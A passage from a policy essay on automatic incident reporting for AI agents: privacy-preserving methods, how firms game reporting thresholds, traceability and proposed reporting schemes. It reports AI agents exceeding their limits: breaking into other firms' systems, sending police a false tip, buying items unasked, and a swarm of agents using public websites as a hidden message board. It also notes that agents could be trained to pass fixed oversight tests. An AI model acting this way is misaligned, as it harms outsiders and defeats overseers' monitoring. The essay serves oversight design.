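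Another approach is to run the detector on the customer's own computer and send only its alerts. The surgeon's letter would then never leave the office. The authority would have to trust that the customer hadn't altered the detector, although special hardware can help by certifying which program is running. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. For instance, a customer disputing a false alarm may have to reveal the private text to prove it was harmless.

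A company could also keep the complete log in encrypted form and open it only under a warrant. It could split the decryption key with a court so that neither could read the log alone. This would suit serious incidents, because investigators could get the details without the authority collecting everybody's logs in advance. But investigators would need other evidence to know which log to open, and they would need it before the company deleted the log. Whoever holds the keys would also be an attractive target for hackers.

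For finding patterns, an authority may not need to read individual logs at all. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, summarises conversations in four steps:

1. A model notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details.
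4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the rest for anything private.

Analysts can then study the groups without reading the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although the individual conversations looked harmless. An authority could look for agents' small, repeated mistakes in the same way. But Clio depends on models to recognise private details, and they may miss some. The fourth step would also discard an incident that happened only once, however serious.

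### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise to a published figure so that the figure reveals very little about any one record. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of incident reports that are identical except that one contains an extra report. A method M of producing the figure is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

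Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 1, adding or removing one report can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who saw the published figure therefore couldn't be at all sure whether a particular report was in the data.

For a simple count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. With that ε, the published count will be within three of the true one about 95% of the time.

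| True number of incidents | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.4 | 0.05% |
| 300 | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 47% |

A regulator could treat a count of 3,000 as exact. But a true count of three could easily come out as one or five, so the regulator couldn't tell whether incidents had risen or fallen.

Some realistic cases require more noise. The example hides a single report, but a company might have up to 30, and hiding all of them would take noise with a standard deviation of about 42. The total noise also grows if companies don't trust the authority with their true counts and instead each add noise before sending them. With 1,000 companies, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 45, which is only 1.5% of 3,000 but 15 times a count of three.

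Noisy counts therefore work well for common incidents, such as wrong orders, where the authority mainly wants to know whether a new version of an agent causes more of them, but not for rare and serious ones. Anthropic found four break-ins in its records, and a noisy count of four would not have helped the companies whose systems Claude had entered. Nor would a count have helped the Philadelphia police, who needed to know that the false tip was on their own website.

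Removing names does little to protect privacy when an incident is rare. Anyone who follows the news can identify the company whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. For such cases the authority needs identifiable details, and privacy has to come from rules on who may open the file, what they may use it for and when they must delete it.

### Should the public see the narratives?

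The authority also has to decide what to publish. NHTSA lets companies keep the narrative and two other fields out of its public crash files. NHTSA's May 2026 notice says federal law prevents the agency from sharing confidential fields with anyone else, including state governments. A state that licenses robotaxis may therefore have to ask the company for an account that NHTSA already has.

In 2019, the Supreme Court made it easier for companies to keep information out of public records releases. Before *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company usually had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Now it is enough that the company normally keeps the information private, at least where the government has promised confidentiality.

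In a 2025 court case over the withheld fields, Tesla argued that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its software performed. That may be true, but car buyers would also like to know how well each version performs. Other large carmakers let NHTSA publish nearly all their narratives, which suggests that publishing them isn't ruinous.

Consumer Reports' argument for publishing what happens on public roads applies only partly to agents. If an agent orders the wrong chairs in a private office, the public has little claim to read about it, and the narrative could reveal the employee's back injury. If an agent breaks into another company's computers or sends the police a false tip, it has affected outsiders, much as a crash on a public road does. An authority could publish narratives of that kind by default and let companies argue for specific deletions rather than black out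 the whole text. A narrative can be useful even when it leaves out who was involved. Anthropic's account of the visa applications, for example, described what the model had done without naming the State Department.

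## Would companies game the thresholds?

A company can file fewer incident reports by having fewer incidents, or by keeping the ones it has below the reporting threshold. Polluters, carmakers, banks and local governments have found several ways to stay below similar thresholds. Automatic reporting would make some of these methods harder and others easier.

### Behaving well on inspection days

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air monitors run only every third or sixth day to save money, and it has published the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around the one-day-in-six monitors on days when they were on and days when they were off. No natural process follows that schedule, so the air should have been equally dirty on monitored and unmonitored days.

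The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and there was almost no gap when its air had been good. Sites that measured every day showed no gap. Local governments probably played a part, since they face penalties when a county exceeds the limit. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less.

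Measuring every day leaves no sampling schedule to game, but somebody can still switch the monitor off. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes an EPA staff study of 1,343 sites that measure fine particles. At 79 of them, the monitor was off more often on high-pollution days than on other days. The watchdog found no proof of bad intent at any site, and heavy smoke could also disable a monitor.

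Volkswagen automated the same trick. US regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published sequence of speeds. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's diesel software detected the sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by testing cars on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating 18 months later.

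If an agent logs every session, automatic reporting makes it harder for a company to improve its behavior only on days when it is monitored. But it could make it easier to cheat as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to reduce emissions during tests, because an agent is entirely software. If an authority checked agents with a fixed set of practice tasks, a developer could train an agent to do well on those tasks, though it would be harder to prepare for reports from ordinary use.

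### Relabelling, splitting and not looking

For years, General Motors (GM) engineers classed a faulty ignition switch as a "customer convenience" problem because it made cars stall. The fault also disabled the airbags, and a compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that many staff had not understood the connection with the airbags, so the label was at least partly an honest mistake. But a 2008 company presentation had advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

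Automation makes it harder for a company to downgrade a single embarrassing incident, because the software applies the same categories every time. But the company usually writes those categories, and a self-serving definition would downgrade thousands of incidents at once.

A company has no need to relabel an incident if the reporting threshold is high enough to exclude it. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German wiki, as a message board. Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the event falls short of every harm in the EU's definition of a serious incident, and this seems right.

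Another way to avoid a reporting threshold is to split transactions. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers break large deposits into smaller ones. An agent could split an order just as easily, but software can also add up the pieces. Banks already have to do this, because their rule applies to a customer's total for the day.

A company can also avoid notice by leaving some of its activity unmonitored. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failing to guard against money laundering, US prosecutors said its automated monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume for about six years. The bank had chosen what the system covered. A law that required automatic reports but let each company choose which sessions to scan would invite similar gaps.

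The sensor itself may be in the wrong place. The economists Grainger, Schreiber and Chang used satellite data to study where US states put new air monitors, and found signs that the states avoided pollution hot spots. Automatic reporting doesn't fix this, because a badly placed sensor still sends misleading readings. For an agent, the equivalent is a logger that records its emails but not what it does in the browser.

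Finally, a company can delete the evidence early. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats during a lawsuit by Epic Games. Google's system automatically deleted many of the chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. That case concerned court evidence, and there seems to be no documented case of a company shortening its logs specifically to avoid incident reports. Volkswagen's staff deliberately destroyed documents, which is easier to prosecute than routine deletion. Automation makes routine deletion easier, but a report sent within seconds will survive even if the company later deletes the log.

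### Did the 2025 crash rules change what companies report?

The crash reporting order counts any system that was on in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a company can't avoid a report by having the system switch off just before impact. In 2022, NHTSA found that in 16 crashes of Teslas at emergency scenes, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average. That doesn't show that Tesla designed it to avoid reports, since a system may also switch off when it can't handle a situation.

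A car traveling at 60 miles an hour covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so to escape the rule, the software would have to foresee the crash from half a mile away and switch itself off. Software that could do that could brake instead. The rule still depends on somebody knowing that the system was on, and for many Level 2 cars, that requires the owner to say so.

The $1,000 threshold for minor ADS crashes is easier to exploit, because the company judges whether the damage is likely to exceed it. A repair that would cost $1,100 at a garage might cost $900 in the company's own workshop. But a low estimate helps only when another vehicle hit the robotaxi and none of the more serious harms occurred. A company might therefore also be tempted to claim that the other car hit the robotaxi, which can be hard to disprove when two cars touch while changing lanes.

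The published counts can't show whether companies have gamed the thresholds, because the rules and the mileage changed at about the same time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites an industry estimate that automated vehicles had driven 70 million miles in the United States by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Waymo alone added about 100 million miles between July 2025 and February 2026.

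The hypothetical fleet below doubles its mileage and drives as well as before. A fifth of its crashes are minor ones in which another driver hits its car, and the new rules leave these out.

| | Old rules | New rules, honest estimates | New rules, low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 20 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Crashes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Reports | 100 | 160 | 150 |
| Reports per million miles | 5 | 4 | 3.75 |

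If the company's estimates are honest, reports rise by 60% and the reported rate falls by a fifth, although neither the driving nor the company's honesty has changed. An outsider who saw 150 reports instead of 160 would have no reason to suspect anything.

Real rates are just as hard to interpret. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over roughly 116 million miles. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles overall, but its figures work out to 2.9 in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. Waymo filed all of the reports, so differences in honesty probably don't explain the gap. Local traffic may explain some of it. The paper also estimates each city's mileage from its share of Waymo's past driving, which probably overstates Austin's crash rate if Waymo has been growing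 faster there.

No published study has settled whether companies changed their conduct after June 2025. A good study would compare crashes per mile before and after that date, counting only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag deployed. To test the $1,000 threshold, researchers would need repair bills or the other drivers' insurance claims, because a crash that a company judges to be below the threshold may go unreported.

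### When silence is cheaper

A company that weighs only money will report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance of being caught × penalty for silence

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost customers and legal fees. Even if the state were certain to find out, staying silent would cost at most $1 million. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million before reporting became cheaper.

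This sum leaves out several things. If the state catches the company, the incident may become public anyway, so the company may pay the $5 million as well as the penalty. It may also face lawsuits over the concealment and lose customers who would have forgiven the incident. Reporting is then cheaper if

chance of being caught > D ÷ (D + F + L)

where D is the cost of disclosure, F is the penalty and L is the extra cost of having hidden the incident.

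| Extra cost of having hidden it (L) | Chance of being caught above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% |
| $20 million | 19% |
| $100 million | 5% |

Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in penalties, but the Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of its emissions scandal at about $21 billion. Managers who might go to prison also have a personal reason to report, and prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees. But these consequences deter people only if they think they are likely to be caught, and the people involved apparently didn't, since the scheme lasted nearly ten years.

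The assumed $5 million cost of reporting may also be too high for California, which keeps the reports confidential. If a confidential report cost only $50,000 in lawyers' time, a $1 million penalty would be enough to make reporting worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught for not reporting exceeded 5%.

Companies don't always withhold incidents when the law might let them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that no US law clearly required them to report. They may have wanted to seem trustworthy, or expected the stories to come out. These disclosures don't show how many other incidents the companies kept to themselves.

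The main advantage of automatic reporting is that the company no longer decides whether to report an incident when it happens. But the company can still consider whether reporting is in its interest earlier, when it chooses what triggers a report and how long to keep the logs.

### Banks that report too much

Heavy penalties can also produce too many reports. US banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, a unit of the Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction involves money laundering or another crime. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

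*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models why banks might report too much. In the model, a bank has a rough idea of how suspicious each transaction is, but it can't pass that on because it can only report the transaction or stay silent. The government fines the bank for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and its reports then contain no more information than if it had reported nothing.

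In the model, a bank will report even a transaction that looks ordinary if

c < b × i × F

Here c is the cost of a report, b is the chance that an ordinary-looking transaction is money laundering, i is the chance that investigators would discover the laundering without a report, and F is the fine. Suppose a report costs $50, one ordinary-looking transaction in 1,000 is money laundering, and investigators would discover 10% of those cases without a report. The bank will report everything once the fine exceeds 50 ÷ (0.001 × 0.1), or $500,000.

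If software cut the cost of a report to one cent, a fine of just over $100 would have the same effect. Takáts warned that cheaper technology could make the problem worse, and automatic reports from agents would cost almost nothing to send.

The evidence for the model is mixed. In the United States, fines and reports rose steeply in the early 2000s, while money laundering prosecutions fell from their 1999 peak. That fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded that Italian banks probably did report too much between 2009 and 2012, although they probably also missed fewer real cases. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections made Italian banks file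 more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

Large numbers of reports can be useful even if nobody reads most of them. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the US tax service opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a filing from a bank or similar business, and investigators searched the filings in 94% of their cases. Still, the Treasury wants fewer weak reports. When FinCEN (2025) announced new guidance in October, it quoted Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley as saying that reports should not overwhelm the system "with noise". Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report merely because a transaction was close to $10,000.

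Under current law, AI companies are more likely to underreport incidents than to overreport them, because SB 53 has a high reporting threshold and a modest penalty. A law that required automatic reports and heavily fined companies for every missed incident would probably lead them to set their triggers to fire at almost anything, adding to the false alarms that detectors already raise.

Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example with one-cent reports, the bank reports everything once the fine reaches about $100. With a $5 fee, the fine would have to reach about $50,000. But a fee also discourages honest reports, so it would suit a scheme with too many reports better than one with too few.

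### What would make gaming harder?

Random audits of full logs would address the problem that Zou found, as long as companies couldn't predict which logs the authority would ask for. Similarly, the EPA's watchdog recommended restricting access to the air monitoring schedule and regularly comparing the monitors' readings with independent data.

Purely random audits would be inefficient for rare incidents, however. If a share s of sessions contains an unreported incident, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n sessions is

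1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If one in 100,000 sessions contains an unreported incident, an authority would need to check about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding one. If it sampled only sessions in which agents spent money or deleted files, and one in 1,000 of those contained an unreported incident, it would need to check about 3,000. It should still sample some other sessions, or companies would learn which kinds it never checks.

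Reports from affected parties are probably the best check, because the company doesn't control them. Outsiders caught Volkswagen, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents in its own systems. Such reports also allow a rough estimate of how many incidents a company leaves out. If customers and suppliers have made 40 confirmed complaints about one company's agents, and the company reported ten of those incidents, it is reporting about a quarter of the incidents that outsiders notice, and possibly a smaller share of the ones they don't.

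Several overlapping triggers are harder to evade than one. The United States introduced suspicious activity reports in 1996 because launderers had learned to work around the $10,000 rule. An agent's software could check the website's address, the day's total spending and whether the customer asked for a refund. To hide the thirty chairs, the company would have to get around all three checks. More triggers also mean more false alarms, so the software might only add a single trigger to a count and send a report when two occur together.

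If companies also had to report how much their agents are used, regulators could notice when one reports unusually few incidents. Suppose similar companies report five incidents per million sessions, and one company reports none in two million. At the usual rate it would have had about ten, and if incidents are independent, the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. The company might have an unusually good agent or give it easier work, so this would justify an audit rather than a fine. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, complains that NHTSA's crash data aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven.

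Hiding an incident should also cost a company more than having one. NHTSA's penalty has an advantage over California's because it grows with time. At the maximum of $27,874 a day, a company that hid one crash would owe $5 million after about six months. But if the authority fined every missed incident that heavily, companies would protect themselves by reporting everything. The authority should keep the large penalties for deliberate concealment, such as switching off the logger or deleting a log after finding an incident in it, and charge little or nothing to a company that failed to notice the thirty chairs.

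## Which agents could a reporting mandate reach?

Audits and penalties work only if regulators can identify someone who controls the record. This is fairly easy for a car because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle, including parts from suppliers. A number plate also links the car to its owner, and in the United States one agency can order a recall.

An AI agent may have no single maker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans, the harness turns its output into actions and feeds back the results, and the scaffold connects it to tools and memory. The purchasing agent that ordered the chairs could combine a Californian developer's model, a start-up's harness, a volunteer's free browser tool and the customer's login.

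The harness is the natural place for a recorder because the agent's actions pass through it. Whether a law could require a recorder there depends on who runs the harness.

### Four ways to run an agent

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe how the evidence is split among three parties. The company that hosts the model can see the text going into and out of it and the account behind it, but not the agent's tools or what the agent does elsewhere. The operator controls the tools and the harness, while the victim sees only the harm.

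| Set-up | Who holds the data | Whom a law could require to install telemetry | Could the user remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer hosts the agent | The developer | The developer | No, except by changing to another agent |
| Another company builds the agent on a developer's paid service | The developer has the model's inputs and outputs, and the builder has the actions | Both | Usually not, but the builder could |
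| A company runs the agent inside its own systems | The company has the actions, and whoever hosts the model has its inputs and outputs | The company, and the maker of the agent's software | Employees perhaps not, but the company could |
| Someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine | The user | In practice, hardly anyone | Yes |

The first set-up is the simplest to regulate, and existing AI laws fit it best. The second is probably more common among commercial products. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A mandate on these three developers would therefore cover the models behind many agents. But the developer would see only the model's instruction to click "place order" and whatever the harness sent back. It might not know whether a person had to approve the purchase. According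 to the index, companies often set up agents that need a good deal of human involvement and then run them with much less.

Claude Code is an example of the third set-up. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Data policies* listed usage telemetry as on by default for customers who used Anthropic's own service, and off by default for those who reached the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud. One setting could switch it off. Companies can also collect the telemetry themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a gateway that a company can run between its staff and the model to send usage data to its own monitoring system. Much of the infrastructure for automatic reports therefore already exists, but it sends data to the employer rather than to an authority. A law could forbid companies to switch it off, but would need audits to check that they hadn't.

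Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Some harnesses, such as OpenClaw, are also free to modify. A law could require harness publishers to include telemetry, but a user could delete that code or ask a coding agent to do it. Making the deletion illegal would help only a little. US law bans removing a vehicle's emissions controls, yet the Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that people had removed them from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade. Modified harnesses would be harder to trace than those trucks, which had number plates.

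A reporting mandate could still reach some agents built on open-weight models. Many customers use these models through hosting companies, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt the models faster than they start running them on their own machines. A hosting company sees a model's inputs and outputs just as a developer does, so a law could give it the same reporting duties.

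### What agents' tools reveal

Nobody seems to know how agent use divides among the four set-ups. The best public evidence is about tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%.

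The second trend makes reporting harder. A tool that only sends payments has an obvious trigger for a report, but a browser tool can order chairs, apply for a visa or read the news, and its log may contain little more than clicks.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so a scheme that started in early 2026 would probably have received far more reports about code than about purchases. But the number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

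These figures leave out tools that companies build for themselves, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool. Models on private machines are just as hard to count. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that they don't appear in data from the online services that route requests to models.

Regulators might also reach some of the agents in the fourth set-up through the tools those agents use. If an agent on a private laptop pays for something, a bank or payment company handles the money, and regulators already supervise those businesses. Stein's monitoring was part of a trial with UK financial authorities. The bank or payment company would still have to recognise that an agent had made the payment, which is difficult when the agent uses a website designed for people. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance to online services, perhaps with higher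 usage limits to encourage operators to choose it. The service could then count agents' transactions and close that entrance in an emergency without shutting out human customers.

### Should the duty extend beyond frontier developers?

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a reporting mandate should reach beyond frontier models. They wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, in response to New York's RAISE Act. The Act relies on the computing power used to train a model, which they consider a poor guide to what an agent might do. They would rather look at the agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Because developers of open-weight models can't easily observe incidents, Matias and Zhang also want reporting to span the supply chain from developer to deployer.

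In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model would have no log of the attack to report.

A reporting mandate based on computing power would miss some agents that cause incidents, because a purchasing agent doesn't need a frontier model. An unwanted order for thirty chairs causes the same trouble if a small model placed it. But computing power is useful as a legal test because a developer can calculate it before releasing a model, whereas an agent's autonomy can change whenever a user turns off approval prompts. A duty on every deployer would also cover many small firms that have never read an activity log. That duty would be more manageable if it applied only to agents that can do specific things, such as spend money above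 a limit or delete other people's records, and if the agent's software wrote the report.

### Incidents with no single culprit

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from different developers share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of its agents spent four days looking for a contact list that didn't exist. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had invented the list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't.

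It isn't obvious whose incident this was. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may fail to find the agent responsible:

- The record is incomplete, or split between organisations that can't join their logs.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- There was no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

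Better records help with the first two problems but not the third. Petrol prices in Germany are a real example of the third, although the software was much simpler than today's agents. Where two or three stations competed and adopted pricing software, their margins rose by roughly 36%, even though the programs had no way to communicate and each was working as intended.

Shared responsibility may be normal when agents work in teams. *AUDITA* (2026) planted faults in teams of agents that solved maths problems, with one agent combining the others' answers. Of the 145 cases that ended badly, 138 had a joint cause. The share is so high partly because the test counts an agent that had a declared duty to prevent the outcome as a cause, along with the agent that made the original error. That definition seems sensible for a regulator, since a checker that misses errors is worth fixing too.

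Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act for assuming that one system causes each incident. They want the guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events, and to let outsiders file reports. The Act leaves some room for this broader coverage, because it includes systems that lead to serious harm "directly or indirectly". But a company that can blame somebody else's agent has an easy excuse not to report. A law could remove that excuse by requiring each company to report what its own agent did, without first deciding who was at fault. The authority could then link the reports if they contained matching information.

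### Tracing an agent to its owner

Hugging Face contained the break-in by OpenAI's agents but could not tell from the attack traffic whom to contact. According to Chocron and colleagues, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

An identifier for each running agent would have made this faster. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) explains why existing clues are weaker substitutes. An access token works with only one service, so it can't show that the same agent caused trouble at several. Internet addresses change, and different users may share one. An agent's identifier could follow it between services and link it to any sub-agents it had created. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to maintenance records for the aircraft and its parts. If the supplier's clerk included the purchasing agent's identifier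 in a complaint, the authority could look up earlier incidents involving that agent or any version of the same system.

Someone who runs an agent on a private machine can leave out its identifier. Thieves could also act under a stolen identifier, or use leaked records to find agents worth attacking. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to judge whether identifier schemes would work at scale. A few months later, in February 2026, NIST began an initiative on agent standards that includes identity among its priorities, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

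Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no identifier. An authority puts an unusual reference code into something the agent is about to read, such as a support message. It then asks the companies that host models to search their logs from a narrow period for that code, and a match reveals the account. If the operator filters out strange codes, the authority can instead vary something the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. The method works only if the agent is still active and the host keeps logs, so it could fail under a zero-retention contract. It also can't trace a model that runs entirely on the operator's own computers.

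### Would a mandate push people towards unmonitored agents?

Criminals have the strongest reason to avoid a monitored agent, yet some have used hosted ones because they were convenient and more capable than the alternatives. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

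That advantage has been shrinking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

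Ordinary businesses already change models readily. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) uses data from a service that passes companies' requests to many models and lets them change models with one line of code. Open-weight models' share of the text it handled rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. But these customers were still using hosted models, and they seem to have switched mainly because of price. There appears to be no study of whether people change agents to avoid incident reporting.

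A simple sum shows how much displacement a mandate could tolerate. It does more good than harm if

(1 − m) × c × B > m × K

Here m is the share of hosted agents' incidents that moves to unmonitored agents, c is the share of the remaining incidents that the mandate catches, B is the harm that each report prevents, and K is the extra harm from each incident that moves, for instance because the developer can no longer block it. If a tenth of incidents move and the mandate catches half of the rest, the mandate is worthwhile unless each incident that moves adds more than 4.5 times the harm that a report prevents.

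The mandate would probably pass this test easily for honest mistakes. A company doesn't expect its agent to order the wrong chairs, so it has little reason to choose a worse agent to hide such mistakes. Hospitals and law firms might switch to agents that don't report in order to protect confidential files, but they would have less reason to if reports contained only a few fields. Deliberate attacks are different because a single attack moved to a non-reporting agent could do more damage than thousands of wrong orders. That is a reason not to rely on reporting to stop attackers, but only a weak reason to give up reports about everyone else.

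### Foreign agents and small offices

Most countries would depend on reports about agents developed abroad. In the AI Agent Index, 21 of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from Chinese companies, while Stein found that about half of tool downloads were outside the United States. Europe's eCall system can alert a nearby emergency centre because a crash happens in one place, but the order for the chairs might involve a German customer, a Californian developer and a Polish supplier.

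The German authority would be the obvious recipient, since it has power over the company that used the agent. It could give its American counterpart the software version and the trigger without naming the customer. A continuous feed of German companies' activity to a US or Chinese agency would be much harder to accept.

Someone also has to read the reports. Chocron and colleagues point to NIST, whose staff add details to publicly reported software vulnerabilities. Submissions more than tripled between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew, so it began to prioritize submissions by risk.

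An authority for agents would start with much less experience. New York's RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, but there don't seem to be published figures for how many people there, or at any similar office, would read the reports. Extending the duty from a few frontier developers to every deployer could multiply the reports long before the office could hire enough staff to read them. It would be safer to begin with hosted agents and a few reliable triggers, then add other deployers once the office can keep up.

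## Which reporting schemes are proposed, and should reporters be shielded?

Most published proposals for AI incident reporting leave the reporting to people. The proposals differ mainly in which incidents they cover, who would investigate, and whether a company that reports should get some protection from penalties.

### What researchers have proposed

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog organisations would have an easy way to report what they had seen. CSET wants all three because each leaves gaps alone. It found, for instance, that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.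 A central authority would set minimum requirements that other agencies could adapt to their own fields, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

Under this scheme, the supplier's clerk could report the thirty chairs even if the company that ordered them kept quiet.

The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a national database with a similar division. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. The article also mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. Reporting that mistake would presumably be voluntary, and few people would do it.

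The break-ins of 2026 prompted a more detailed proposal. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that governments:

1. require developers to report near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
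4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours, which are legal promises that a party who reports in good faith will face no penalty, or a smaller one
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry

A reporting scheme that covered near misses and testing would probably have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials said did not meet the state's threshold. GovAI thinks METR's voluntary investigation left important questions open because its scope was limited, and points out that EU law doesn't require an independent investigation.

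*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting scheme has to make. The last column applies them to automatic reports from agents.

| Choice | Options | With automatic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable | Still open |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | Software reports to an authority |
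| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Whatever the triggers can detect |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation that exposes people to the hazard, near miss, or harm | Near misses and harm together, because the software often can't tell them apart |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Either, though a voluntary scheme would miss companies that opt out |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Known to the authority, if the report identifies the agent |
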